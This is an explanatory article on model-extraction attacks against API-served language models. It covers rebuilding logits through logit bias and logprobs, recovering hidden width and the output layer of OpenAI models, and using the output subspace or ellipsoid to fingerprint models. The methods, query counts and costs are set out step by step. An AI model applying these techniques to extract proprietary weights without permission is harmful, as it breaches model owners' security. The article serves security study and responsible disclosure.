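The attack recovered a width of 757 for GPT-2 Small, 11 less than the true width of 768. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues ran 10,000 queries and examined the model's hidden vectors directly. At the default precision, the vectors spanned only 757 dimensions, so the attack had correctly measured the rank of the outputs. At 64-bit precision, the vectors spanned all 768 dimensions, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were far below the rest, and rounding at the default precision had hidden them.

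An attacker can't detect this kind of mistake from the size of the drop. In one of Khilar's toy models, the width was 64 but the hidden vectors spanned only 40 dimensions, and the attack returned 40 with no sign that the model was wider. For GPT-2 Small, an attacker could make a good guess at the true width, because developers tend to choose round numbers. All the true widths in the table are multiples of 64, and the first multiple above 757 is 768.

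A dimension that barely affects the logits can still matter inside the model. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the 5% of directions that have the least effect through W in Meta's LLaMA 2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, an early block adds a large vector along these directions at the first token. Attention heads with nothing useful to attend to can attend to that token, and the last few layers remove the vector before it reaches W. Filtering out these directions at an early layer made the model's predictions much worse.

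### Telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm

The same logit vectors also reveal which normalisation method a model uses. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from each hidden vector, which confines the hidden vectors to h − 1 dimensions. Most models then add a learned bias, which shifts the vectors off that subspace, so together they span h dimensions again. Subtracting one logit vector from the others cancels the bias, so if the model uses LayerNorm, the differences span only h − 1 dimensions.

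When h = 2, every vector has the form (a, −a) after its average is subtracted, so all the vectors lie on one line through the origin. Adding a bias of (1, 0) turns (1, −1) and (−1, 1) into (2, −1) and (0, 1), which are linearly independent. But the difference between any two of the shifted vectors, such as (2, −2) for this pair, still lies on the original line.

The attacker therefore finds the width twice, once from the answers and once from their differences. A drop of 1 indicates LayerNorm, and no drop indicates RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues correctly identified LayerNorm in GPT-2 and Pythia and RMSNorm in LLaMA. For models that ran at less than 32-bit precision, they had to subtract the average of all the answers instead of a single answer, and calculating that average at low precision helped.

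The test was also run on Gopher-7B, which combines RMSNorm with bias terms, to check whether the biases would cause a false result, and they did not. The test detected LayerNorm in two of OpenAI's models, ada and babbage, as well as in the open models.

LayerNorm may also explain why the recovered widths of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B were one too low. If the bias is small, the dimension it restores has a small singular value, which is easy to mistake for rounding error. Carlini and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and their attack recovered the exact width of Pythia-6.9B, which also uses LayerNorm.

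### Why 8-bit and 4-bit weights make no difference

Quantising a model, which means rounding its weights to save memory and run it faster, did not disrupt the attack on LLaMA 7B. Carlini and colleagues tested the model in its usual 16-bit form and with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and recovered the same width from all three versions after the same number of queries.

This result is expected from the rank argument, because rounding the entries of W leaves it with h columns, so the logits still lie in a space of at most h dimensions. Rounding weights in earlier layers changes the hidden vectors but not their dimension. Only errors that arise during or after the final multiplication can take the logits outside that space, and in this test those errors were too small to affect the result.

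### How much of the model W contains

W makes up a smaller share of the parameters in larger models, because it grows in proportion to the width while the matrices in each block grow roughly with the width squared, and larger models also have more blocks. In GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and about 124 million parameters, W accounts for nearly a third of the parameters. In LLaMA 7B, it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the parameters. In LLaMA 65B, it has about 262 million entries, or 0.4%.

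GPT-2 also uses W as its input embedding table, so each token's row is the vector to which the model adds position information before the first block. Recovering the output matrix of such a model therefore also recovers its input table, up to an invertible matrix. LLaMA 2 has separate input and output tables, and the attack recovers only the output one. In both models, the attacker still has none of the attention or feed-forward matrices in the blocks.

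## OpenAI's production models, queried through their public API

To find a language model's width, h, an attacker needs logits for more than h tokens on each of more than h prompts. In January 2024, OpenAI's API returned only the logprobs of the five most likely next tokens, not logits. But it let customers adjust logits before the softmax, and Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could combine these two features to reconstruct the full list of logits, up to a constant.

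### The API and the permission to attack it

The adjustment was the logit bias, a number from −100 to 100 that the service added to a token's logit. A customer could set a bias for each of up to 300 tokens. This has ordinary uses, such as adding 100 to the logits of "yes" and "no" to get a one-word answer, or subtracting 100 from a word's logit to keep it out of the text.

Carlini and colleagues write in a post that they saw no interesting use for their 2020 method until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on production models. They built a proof of concept in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular ones that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked there. They waited for a standard 90-day disclosure period, during which Google and OpenAI prepared changes to their APIs, and published in March 2024. Anthropic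 had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

OpenAI gave the researchers advance permission to attack five of its models. They had no such permission for any other production model, so the paper reports no extraction from GPT-4 or Google's PaLM-2, although the attack applied to both. OpenAI confirmed the results, and the researchers then deleted the data. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI.

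### Rebuilding logits with a reference token

If the API had returned the five highest logits, the attacker could easily have recovered the logits of all tokens, five at a time. Adding a large number B to the logits of any five tokens would put them in the top five, and subtracting B from the returned values would give their original logits.

Logprobs complicate this because of the softmax. If token i has logit z_i and the attacker adds B to it, the API returns

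y_i = z_i + B − ln N,

where N is the total that softmax divides by, the sum of e raised to each adjusted logit. N depends on every token in the vocabulary, so the attacker doesn't know it, and it changes whenever the attacker adds B to different tokens.

The solution is to keep one token in every answer as a reference. The attacker first sends the prompt with no bias and notes the most likely token, R. In each later query, they add B to four other tokens and leave R alone. If B is large enough, the top five are those four tokens and R. The logprob of R is

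y_R = z_R − ln N,

with the same N, because both logprobs come from the same answer. Subtracting one equation from the other removes N:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

Suppose a model has seven tokens. R has a logit of 6, tokens 1 to 4 have logits of 2, 0, −1 and −3, and the other two have logits of 4 and 3. The attacker knows none of these numbers. With B = 10, tokens 1 to 4 rise to 12, 10, 9 and 7, so they and R make up the top five. N is about 194,459, and ln N is about 12.178. The API returns a logprob of −6.178 for R, along with these:

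| Token | Logprob returned | Difference from R's logprob | After subtracting B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.178 | 6 | −4 |
| 2 | −2.178 | 4 | −6 |
| 3 | −3.178 | 3 | −7 |
| 4 | −5.178 | 1 | −9 |

The last column is correct. Token 1's logit, for example, is 2 − 6 = −4 relative to R's.

The formula printed in the paper, z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i − B, has the sign of B reversed. For token 1 it gives −6 − 10 = −16, which would put token 1's logit 16 above R's, although R is the most likely token.

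The attacker can set z_R to 0, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, and repeat the process with the next four tokens. Each query gives four logits, so the attack needs 0.25 queries per logit. It stays within the limit of 300 tokens because it adjusts only four at a time. For a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, like GPT-4's, getting all the logits for one prompt takes about 25,000 queries.

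### Getting several prompts from one query

OpenAI charged by the token, and most APIs also limit how many queries a customer can send in a given time, so an attacker wants to use few tokens and few queries. The shortest possible query has one input token and one output token and yields four logits, or half a token per logit. But gpt-3.5-turbo added seven tokens of overhead to every query, which raised the total to 9/4 = 2.25 tokens per logit.

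The attack needs many prompts, so it would be cheaper if one query could cover several. OpenAI's API once made this easy by returning logprobs for the tokens of the prompt as well as the output, so each prefix of a long prompt could serve as a separate prompt. OpenAI removed that option in 2023.

Carlini and colleagues instead made the model write the extra prompts itself. They chose a token x, added B to its logit, and added a smaller number, B′, to the logits of four others. The model then outputs x over and over, and the API reports five logprobs each time. The first set belongs to the original prompt, the second to the prompt followed by x, the third to the prompt followed by x twice, and so on. Here x serves as the reference token. Since it has a bias of its own, the formula becomes

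z_i − z_x = y_i − y_x + B − B′.

B′ has to be large enough to bring the four tokens into the top five, but small enough that the model never outputs one of them instead of x. If it did, the later prompts would differ between queries, and the attacker couldn't combine the answers.

If the model outputs m tokens per query, the attack uses 1/(4m) queries and (1 + m)/(4m) tokens per logit. With ten output tokens, that is 0.025 queries and 0.275 tokens. Including the seven tokens of overhead in each query raises the token count to 0.45 per logit, a fifth of the 2.25 needed with single-token answers. Carlini and colleagues used this version on OpenAI's models.

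### Doing without the reference token

The reference token takes up one of the five places in every answer. Carlini and colleagues also worked out how to use all five places for new tokens. If b_j is the bias on token j, the definition of softmax can be rearranged into

e^(b₁) · e^(z₁) + e^(b₂) · e^(z₂) + … = e^(b_i − y_i) · e^(z_i).

The attacker chose the biases and can see y_i, so the only unknowns are the values e^(z_j), and the equation is linear in them. Each logprob the API returns gives one equation of this form. With v tokens, v − 1 independent equations determine the unknowns up to a common factor, which corresponds to the usual constant added to every logit. The method works with any mixture of biases, and an attacker with more equations than unknowns can use least squares, as with a linear model.

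In theory this should take 0.2 queries per logit, but it took 0.64, and the recovered logits were less accurate. A large bias reduces accuracy because it gives the five chosen tokens almost all of the probability, and the attacker must subtract their total from 1 to find the share of all the other tokens. If the total is 99.9999%, an error of one ten-millionth in it changes that share by 10%. A smaller bias makes the result less sensitive to such errors, but some of the chosen tokens may not reach the top five, and the attacker then has to query again.

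### When the API returns only one logprob

A provider might respond by reporting only the most likely token's logprob and allowing only a bias of −1. The reference-token method would then fail, because the attacker could not boost a chosen token enough for it to be reported, or see two logprobs at once. Carlini and colleagues consider these limits much tighter than any practical API would set, but they found that an attack is still possible.

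The attacker sends the prompt once without a bias and once with a bias of −1 on some token t. Lowering t's logit makes t less likely and every other token slightly more likely, including the top one. The size of that increase depends on t's original probability.

If t's probability is p, lowering its logit by 1 reduces its contribution to N from pN to pN/e. The total drops to N(1 − p + p/e), while the top token's logit stays the same. Let y be the top token's logprob before the change and y′ its logprob after. Then

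y − y′ = ln(1 − p + p/e), and so p = (1 − e^(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e).

Take the model with three tokens and logits of 1, 2 and 3. The top token's logprob is −0.4076. With a bias of −1 on the second token, the logits become 1, 1 and 3, and the top token's logprob rises to −0.2395. The difference is −0.1681, e raised to that power is 0.8453, and p = 0.1547/0.6321 = 0.245. This is the second token's true probability, and its logarithm is the logprob of −1.41 that the API didn't show. (The main text of the paper calls the result of this formula a logprob, but the derivation in its appendix correctly treats it as a probability.)

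The attack takes one query per token, plus the initial query without a bias. It is less accurate for extremely unlikely tokens, which make up most of a large vocabulary. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the top token's logprob changes by only 0.0000006, and rounding in the API's output can hide a change that small.

### When the API returns no logprobs

Even an API that returns only text reveals logits if it accepts a logit bias. The attacker sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to 0, so the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. The attacker then adds a bias to another token and checks whether the model outputs that token instead. The smallest bias that changes the output equals the gap between the two tokens' original logits.

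The attacker can find that bias by repeated halving, as with the decision boundary of a linear classifier. In the model with logits of 1, 2 and 3, the first token is 2 below the third. It wins with biases of 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125, but loses with 1.5625. After these six queries, the attacker knows that the gap is between 1.5625 and 3.125. After ten queries, the range is about 0.1 wide.

This only works for tokens whose logits are less than 100 below the top token's, because the API caps the bias at 100. On most models, every token met that condition for the prompts Carlini and colleagues used. An attacker can extend the range somewhat by also giving the top token a negative bias.

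An attacker who biases one token at a time misses most of what each answer could reveal. If the attacker adds a bias to many tokens at once, the winning token's adjusted logit must be at least as high as every other token's. For example, suppose the attacker adds 1.5 to the logits of the first and second tokens of the small model, raising them to 2.5 and 3.5. The second token wins, so the attacker learns that its original logit was at most 1.5 below the third token's and at least as high as the first's.

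With 300 tokens, each answer gives 300 inequalities of this kind, and the attacker can chain them together. If one logit is at least 3 above a second, and the second is at least 1 above a third, the first is at least 4 above the third. Finding the chains that give the tightest limits is the same problem as finding the shortest routes between points on a map, for which fast algorithms exist. For 300 tokens, the calculation takes about as long as the API takes to answer, or less.

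A query is most informative when every outcome is about equally likely, so Carlini and colleagues chose each bias to bring its token level with the top token if the token's logit was about 98% of the way up its possible range. Each of the 300 tokens then has roughly a 2% chance of beating the top token, which wins about one time in 301. The natural choice, assuming that each logit lies in the middle of its range, would give each token about an even chance of beating the top token. The top token would then win only if all 300 fell short, which has a chance of one in 2³⁰⁰.

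### Precision and query counts

Carlini and colleagues measured how many bits of the recovered logits agreed with the true ones on average. Each extra bit halves the error.

| Method | What the API returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens and a reference | Top five logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five tokens, no reference | Top five logprobs | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of −1 | Top logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 |
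| Halving, one token at a time | Token only | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens, middle of the range | Token only | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens, balanced outcomes | Token only | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The method with a reference token is the most precise and needs the fewest queries. Its 23 bits of precision are close to the 24 that ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps. Without logprobs, the best method needs about 15 times as many queries. It is still far more precise than the method that uses one logprob and a bias of only −1, so being able to choose large biases improved the attacker's precision more than access to the logprob did.

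No method can do much better without logprobs. If each answer names one of about 300 tokens, it carries at most log₂ 300, or 8.2, bits of information. A logit that could be anywhere in a range of width 100 takes log₂(100/ε) bits to pin down to within ε. Dividing the second number by the first gives a lower bound of about

0.81 + 0.12 · log₂(1/ε)

queries per logit. For 6 to 23 bits of precision, that is 1.53 to 3.57 queries. At 18 bits it is about 3.0, compared with the 3.7 of the best attack. If the API let customers adjust all 100,000 tokens of a large vocabulary at once, each answer could carry twice as much information, and the bound would be half as high.

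The bound assumes each logit is equally likely to take any value in the range. The logits of a real model tend to cluster, so an attacker who knew their typical distribution would need less information to recover them. Carlini and colleagues left attacks that exploit this clustering to future work.

### Results on five models

To attack OpenAI's models, Carlini and colleagues rebuilt logits with the reference-token method. They then counted the large singular values to find each model's width and used the SVD to recover W up to an unknown h × h matrix. They found the width of all five models, and OpenAI confirmed that each was exactly right. They extracted the full output matrix of only two, the GPT-3 models ada and babbage.

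| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Full output matrix | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Extracted, error 5 × 10⁻⁴ | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Extracted, error 7 × 10⁻⁴ | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but withheld | $200 | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but withheld | $800 | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

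One sentence in the paper says that both attacks worked on all five models, but notes to Carlini and colleagues' table of results say that they did not run the full extraction on the last three, to keep the weights secure. They estimated the cost of those extractions from the models' sizes. The page for TWIML's podcast episode about the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*, credits the paper with stealing the last layer of ChatGPT and PaLM-2, but the researchers published no such extraction for either.

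The reported query counts are consistent with the method. Finding ada's width requires logits for slightly more than 1,024 tokens on slightly more than 1,024 prompts, or about 260,000 queries at four logits each. The paper reports fewer than 2 million. Recovering the full matrix requires logits for the whole vocabulary. If ada has the same 50,257 tokens as GPT-2, that is about 12.9 million queries, and the paper reports fewer than 20 million. Longer outputs would reduce these estimates further. By the same calculation, babbage, which is twice as wide, requires about 25.7 million queries for the full matrix, and the paper reports fewer than 40 million.

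For the gpt-3.5-turbo models, the paper gives fewer than 40 million queries to find the width and an estimated 400 million to extract the matrix. Its estimate of 4 million queries for babbage-002's full matrix is probably a misprint, since it gives the same number for finding the width alone but lists the full matrix at six times the cost.

If ada uses GPT-2's vocabulary, its output matrix has about 51 million entries, while the unknown 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has about 1 million. After the same alignment used for the open models, the errors for ada and babbage are similar to those for the two GPT-2 models and roughly ten times those for Pythia and LLaMA.

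OpenAI agreed to let the researchers publish the first three widths because it had already withdrawn those models from service, but it asked them not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Carlini and colleagues later thought of using logits to tell LayerNorm from RMSNorm, but they couldn't try this on GPT-3.5 because they had deleted its logprobs.

### What the last layer is worth

Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of knowing a model's last layer. They present the attack mainly as proof that extraction can work on production models, and say it was the first to steal precise information about a deployed transformer. They had previously dismissed such attacks as impractical.

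The width may be the most useful result because it tends to rise with a model's total number of parameters. OpenAI had declined to disclose that number for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Outsiders previously had to guess. In 2021, for example, Gao tried to infer the sizes of OpenAI's API models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose sizes were public. The matrix might help with other attacks on the same model. Comparing it before and after fine-tuning, in which a provider trains a model further on a customer's data, could also show whether the provider's service changes the last layer or only other parts of the model.

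It is not clear that any of this threatens a developer more than functional copying, which needs only a model's ordinary answers, and Carlini and colleagues leave the question open.

Carlini and colleagues also know of no way to extend the attack to a second layer. The attack does recover the hidden vectors, up to the same unknown matrix, and these are the output of everything below W. But the hidden vectors normally fill all h dimensions, so their rank gives no information about the layers that produced them. In their post, Carlini and colleagues say the attack could "Probably not" be extended to a whole model, at least not directly, because a single non-linear step breaks it.

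## GPT-3.5-turbo measured from outside, and models identified by their outputs

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently and published it in the same month, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated the width of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, a number that OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold for two other versions. OpenAI did not confirm the estimate, so it depends on the measurement and on some assumptions about how developers choose widths. The paper also shows that the same kind of data can reveal which model produced an output.

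### Turning probabilities back into logits

Finlayson and colleagues removed the unknown constant from OpenAI's logprobs by subtracting each answer's average, as in the method already described. Statisticians who study proportions call this transformation the centred log-ratio:

clr(p)ᵢ = ln pᵢ − (ln p₁ + … + ln p_v)/v.

Finlayson and colleagues developed their own version of the reference-token method to get a logprob for every token. It combines the answers to thousands of queries about one prompt, so it works only if they all come from the same set of logits. OpenAI's API did not meet this condition, because repeating a query could return slightly different probabilities. The researchers suggested that OpenAI might be running several copies of the model on different hardware, and treated each answer as coming from one of n fixed sets of logits, chosen at random.

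They solved this by leaving the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. The gap between those tokens' logprobs equals the gap between their logits, whatever biases the other tokens receive, so the attacker can use it to sort the answers by copy. For example, if one copy gives the two tokens logits of 6.000 and 4.000, and another gives them 6.001 and 3.998, the gaps are 2.000 and 2.003.

This leaves only three of the five reported places for new tokens. The attacker also has to repeat each query about n times on average to get an answer from the desired copy. With four copies and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one prompt takes about 133,000 queries instead of 25,000.

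### From a drop at 4,600 to a guess of 4,096

Finlayson and colleagues first checked the method on open Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024. For each model, the singular values dropped exactly at the true width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

They concluded that the true width was probably 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two (4,096 is 2¹²) and because errors in the data can add dimensions, which would make the model look wider than it is.

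The first reason is weak because some widths that OpenAI has confirmed or published are not powers of two, including 1,536 for babbage-002 and 768 and 1,600 for two GPT-2 models. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead round their width estimates to the nearest multiple of 128. Under that rule, the measurement suggests a width of 4,608 (36 × 128), the only multiple of 128 between 4,600 and 4,650.

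The second reason is possible but would require many corrupted answers. A corrupted answer adds a dimension only if it lies outside the space spanned by all the others. For a model of width 4,096 to look 4,600 wide, at least 504 of the answers, or about one in twelve, would have to be corrupted, each in a different way. An API that mixes answers from several copies of a model might produce such errors, but Finlayson and colleagues give the figure of 504 only as an illustration and do not identify any corrupted answers.

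They also treat the top of the range as an upper limit on the width. But errors can also make an estimate too low, as when rounding hid 11 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. The withheld measurements would be strong evidence either way, though OpenAI might have changed the width between versions.

The paper also suggests that gpt-3.5-turbo has around 7 billion active parameters, because most known transformers with a width of 4,096, including LLaMA 7B and Pythia-6.9B, are about that size. But the number of parameters also depends on the number of blocks, which can't be determined from the singular values. Doubling the blocks would roughly double the total. If the width is 4,608 and the number of blocks is the same as in LLaMA 7B, the total is closer to 9 billion. Finlayson and colleagues reply that unusually narrow or wide models often perform worse, so a developer would have reason to avoid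 them.

The 7 billion figure covers only active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each block contains several alternative sets of weights and uses only some of them for each token, so the model could have a width of 4,096 and many times 7 billion parameters in total. The only measured result is the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. The width of 4,096 is a guess based on convention, and the parameter count is a further guess based on that width.

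In their 2025 work on the cost of a more complete extraction, the same researchers used 4,650 as the model's width and described it as an upper limit.

### Why the outputs identify the model

All the logit vectors that a model of width h can produce lie in one h-dimensional subspace, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image. In the earlier example with four tokens and a width of 2, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. These two equations depend only on W, so they hold for every prompt. The logit vector (1, 2, 4, 0) must therefore have come from another model, since 1 + 2 is not 4.

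The outputs of real models satisfy far more equations of this kind. Pythia-70M has a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304, so each of its outputs satisfies nearly 50,000 of them. Another model's output is extremely unlikely to satisfy them all by chance.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of Pythia-70M, copies of its parameters saved during training. They took one output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 and used least squares to fit it as a combination of outputs from each of several checkpoints in turn. The mismatch was close to zero only for the checkpoint that had produced the output, and clearly larger for the checkpoints just before and after it and for those of similar models. The test needs a logprob for every token, but the tester does not have to know the prompt.

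Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, propose using the subspace to prove ownership. A developer who suspects that another company is serving its model can collect logits from that company's API and check whether they lie in its own model's subspace. A hidden prompt doesn't disguise the model, because it changes the hidden vectors but not W. A match is strong evidence that the model is the developer's. A mismatch proves little because, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, the other company could fine-tune the model slightly to avoid detection.

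The equations also reduce the number of queries needed for each new prompt. Once an attacker has h independent outputs, they can measure h suitable logits for a new prompt and calculate the rest. In the four-token example, if the first two logits are 1 and 2, the other two must be 3 and 0. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, an attacker who gets four logits per query needs about 1,000 queries per prompt instead of 25,000.

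The same information can reveal tokens that the model can never rank first. Researchers previously seemed to need W itself to find them.

### What a change in the outputs says about an update

Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. A customer who repeats the same prompts and measures the subspace again can narrow down what changed:

| Logits for the same prompts | Subspace | Likely explanation |
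|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or training that left W alone |
| Different | Partly different | Low-rank update to W |
| Different | Different | Full fine-tuning |

Small differences in the logits could come from different copies of an unchanged model, so the customer first has to account for the API's normal variation.

LoRA, a popular and efficient fine-tuning method, produces low-rank updates by adding the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to a weight matrix. This product has a small rank r. If the provider applies LoRA to the output matrix, W becomes W + AB. The columns of AB span at most r dimensions, so outputs from before and after the update together span at most h + r. With h = 4,096 and r = 16, that is 4,112 dimensions, compared with up to 8,192 for two unrelated models of the same width. Finlayson and colleagues propose a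 more detailed analysis that would separate W from AB, but leave the algorithm to future work. If LoRA changes only the earlier layers, the subspace stays the same and the outputs look like those of a model with a new hidden prompt.

### Identification without logprobs

The lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026) gives an example of why customers might want such tests. In September 2024, a developer announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model. Three days later, a user claimed that the API offered under that name was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and deleting the word "claude" from the answers. A subspace test would have needed full logprobs from both services to settle the matter.

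If an API returns only text, investigators can still compare how often models choose particular words. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that asks for a single token at a time and compares how often each model gives each answer. The study covered 165 models in four languages, using about 326,000 requests that cost less than $35 in total. When the test was set so that false matches and missed matches were equally common, the rate of each was 7.3%, or 10.6% with only about 120 queries per check. The test could not distinguish one company's flagship model from an open Qwen model.

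This evidence is statistical, and two separately trained models could produce similar outputs. The subspace test compares thousands of equations and is much more specific, but it requires far more access.

### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

Normalisation makes the logits lie on an ellipsoid, which narrows W down further than the subspace does. Carlini and colleagues describe in an appendix how fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown.

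Suppose that h = 2, that the model scales every hidden vector to length 1, and that the rows of W for two of the tokens are (2, 0) and (1, 1). The hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) then give those tokens logits of (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1.2, 1.4). The attacker sees only the logits and looks for an ellipse ax² + bxy + cy² = 1 that passes through all three points:

4a + 2b + c = 1
c = 1
1.44a + 1.68b + 1.96c = 1

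The solution is a = 0.5, b = −1 and c = 1. The equations are linear in a, b and c even though the ellipse is curved.

To recover W, the attacker writes these coefficients as a symmetric matrix, with b split equally between the two off-diagonal entries. The matrix has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and its inverse has rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). The entries of the inverse are the dot products of the rows of W. The dot product of the first row with itself is 4, so its length is 2. The second row has length √2, and the dot product of the two rows is 2, so the angle between them is 45 degrees.

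The attacker now knows the length of every row and the angle between any two, but not which way they point. The rows (0, 2) and (−1, 1), a quarter turn from the originals, have the same lengths and the same angle between them, and the attacker cannot distinguish them from the originals with any query.

In their 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues had suggested another way to reach this point, by assuming that all the rows of W have the same length. But that gives only one equation per token. For Pythia-70M, that means 50,304 equations for 131,328 unknowns, too few to determine the answer even if the assumption were exactly true.

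### Eight million unknowns

In h dimensions, the equation of an ellipsoid has one coefficient for each square and each product of two coordinates, which makes h(h + 1)/2. If the final normalisation layer adds a bias, the ellipsoid is no longer centred on the origin, and the equation needs h more coefficients. The total is

h(h + 1)/2 + h = h(h + 3)/2.

For h = 2 that is 5, and for h = 4,096 it is 4,096 × 4,099/2 = 8,394,752. Each output gives one equation, so the attacker needs at least that many outputs, compared with 4,096 to find the subspace. With LayerNorm the ellipsoid has one dimension fewer, so h − 1 replaces h in the formula.

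Finding an ellipsoid that fits too few outputs may mean nothing. *Sharp Phase Transition for Ellipsoid Fitting* (de la Cerda, Potechin and colleagues, 2026) proves that up to about h²/4 random points in h dimensions, with normally distributed coordinates, almost always lie on some centred ellipsoid, while a larger number almost never do. For a model of width h = 4,096, the threshold is about 4.2 million points. A model's outputs are not random points of this kind, but the theorem shows that an ellipsoid can fit millions of points that were not generated from one.

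### Success on a small model

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did the fit on a trained language model with about 1 million parameters and a width of 64. The fit requires at least 2,079 outputs for a model of that width with LayerNorm. They collected up to about 40,000, using ordinary text as prompts.

The main difficulty was a small number, ε, that normalisation layers add to avoid dividing by zero. It makes each normalised vector slightly too short, so the logits fall just inside the ellipsoid. As a result, the fitting method of Carlini and colleagues sometimes returned a different kind of curved surface on small models. Finlayson and colleagues used a method that fits only ellipsoids.

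The recovered ellipsoid closely matched the true one in position, proportions and orientation. The stretch factors were slightly too small, as expected from ε. More outputs improved the fit at first, but beyond a certain number the remaining error came mostly from ε. The researchers expect this error to be smaller in larger models, whose normalised vectors are closer to the correct length.

Khilar asked what the recovered hidden vectors reveal about the layer below W. In the toy model whose hidden vectors spanned 40 dimensions, the vectors lay on a curved surface of 8 dimensions, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that takes up two dimensions. Comparing nearby vectors gave an estimate of 7 to 8 for the surface's dimension. An attacker could therefore detect a narrow non-linear layer but not recover it, because 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in its first matrix could vary freely without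 affecting any output.

### Why nobody has done it at production scale

The number of queries grows roughly with the cube of the width h, because the attacker needs about h²/2 outputs and has to measure h logits for each. At a width of 4,096 and four logits per query, that is about 8.6 billion queries. An attacker sending 1,000 per second would need about 100 days.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost using OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

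| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

The last figure is hypothetical because it applies GPT-4 Turbo's price to a model of Llama's size. The cost for gpt-3.5-turbo drops to about $103,000 if its width is 4,096. For comparison, Carlini and colleagues put the cost at $12 for recovering babbage-002's output matrix up to an unknown invertible matrix.

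The attacker then has to solve for the coefficients. Standard methods for solving n equations in n unknowns take time proportional to n³. Since n is about h²/2, where h is the model's width, the time grows as h⁶, and doubling the width multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed their fit on 64 processors at widths from 8 to 256 and extrapolated to larger widths. In the conference version of the paper, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026) estimated that the fit would take 4 years for babbage-002, 254 years for a model with a width of 4,096, and 16,167 years for Llama 3 70B.

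They advise readers not to take these numbers too seriously. Going from a width of 256 to 4,096 multiplies the time by nearly 17 million, so a small error in the measured times becomes a large one. The estimates also don't follow h⁶ exactly, since scaling down from 254 years by that rule would give about 8 months for babbage-002.

The estimates also depend on the algorithm and computer. Plain elimination takes about 2n³/3 operations, or roughly 4 × 10²⁰ at a width of 4,096. The largest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second and could in principle finish in minutes. But they would have to hold a matrix of about 560 terabytes, and plain elimination doesn't guarantee that the result is an ellipsoid. Rounding errors in the logits might also ruin the fit. Nobody has shown that the calculation works at this scale, but the 254-year estimate is for one program on 64 processors and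 is not a lower limit.

Finlayson and colleagues tried to speed up their program, but GPUs ran out of memory for larger models, and approximate methods made the recovered ellipsoid far too inaccurate.

*Ellipsoids from Tangents* (October 2026) describes a different, general method of fitting an ellipsoid, which uses points on it together with the flat surfaces that touch it there. In h dimensions, a point with its tangent surface supplies h equations instead of one, so about h/2 such points could replace h²/2 ordinary ones. But an attacker would have to nudge the hidden vector slightly in many directions to find a tangent surface, and prompts don't allow such fine control. The number of unknowns also stays the same, so the method would save queries but not make the final calculation much easier.

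### Why a cheap constraint is easy to forge

A signature is useful as evidence only if other people can't produce it. The subspace isn't, because anyone who has collected h outputs can add and scale them to make new vectors that satisfy the same equations. In the four-token example, adding the answers (1, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 4, 5) gives (4, 3, 7, 5). The third entry is still the sum of the first two, and the fourth is still twice the first minus the second, so the vector passes the test even though the model may never have produced it. A forger can also choose the combination to make almost any word the most likely token.

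An ellipsoid is harder to imitate, because sums of its points usually lie off it. The points (2, 1) and (0, 1) are on the ellipse 0.5x² − xy + y² = 1, but their sum, (2, 2), makes the left side 2. Dividing the sum by √2 would put it on the ellipse, but a forger can't calculate that factor without knowing the ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues know of no general way to forge a point without first fitting the ellipsoid, though they can't rule one out.

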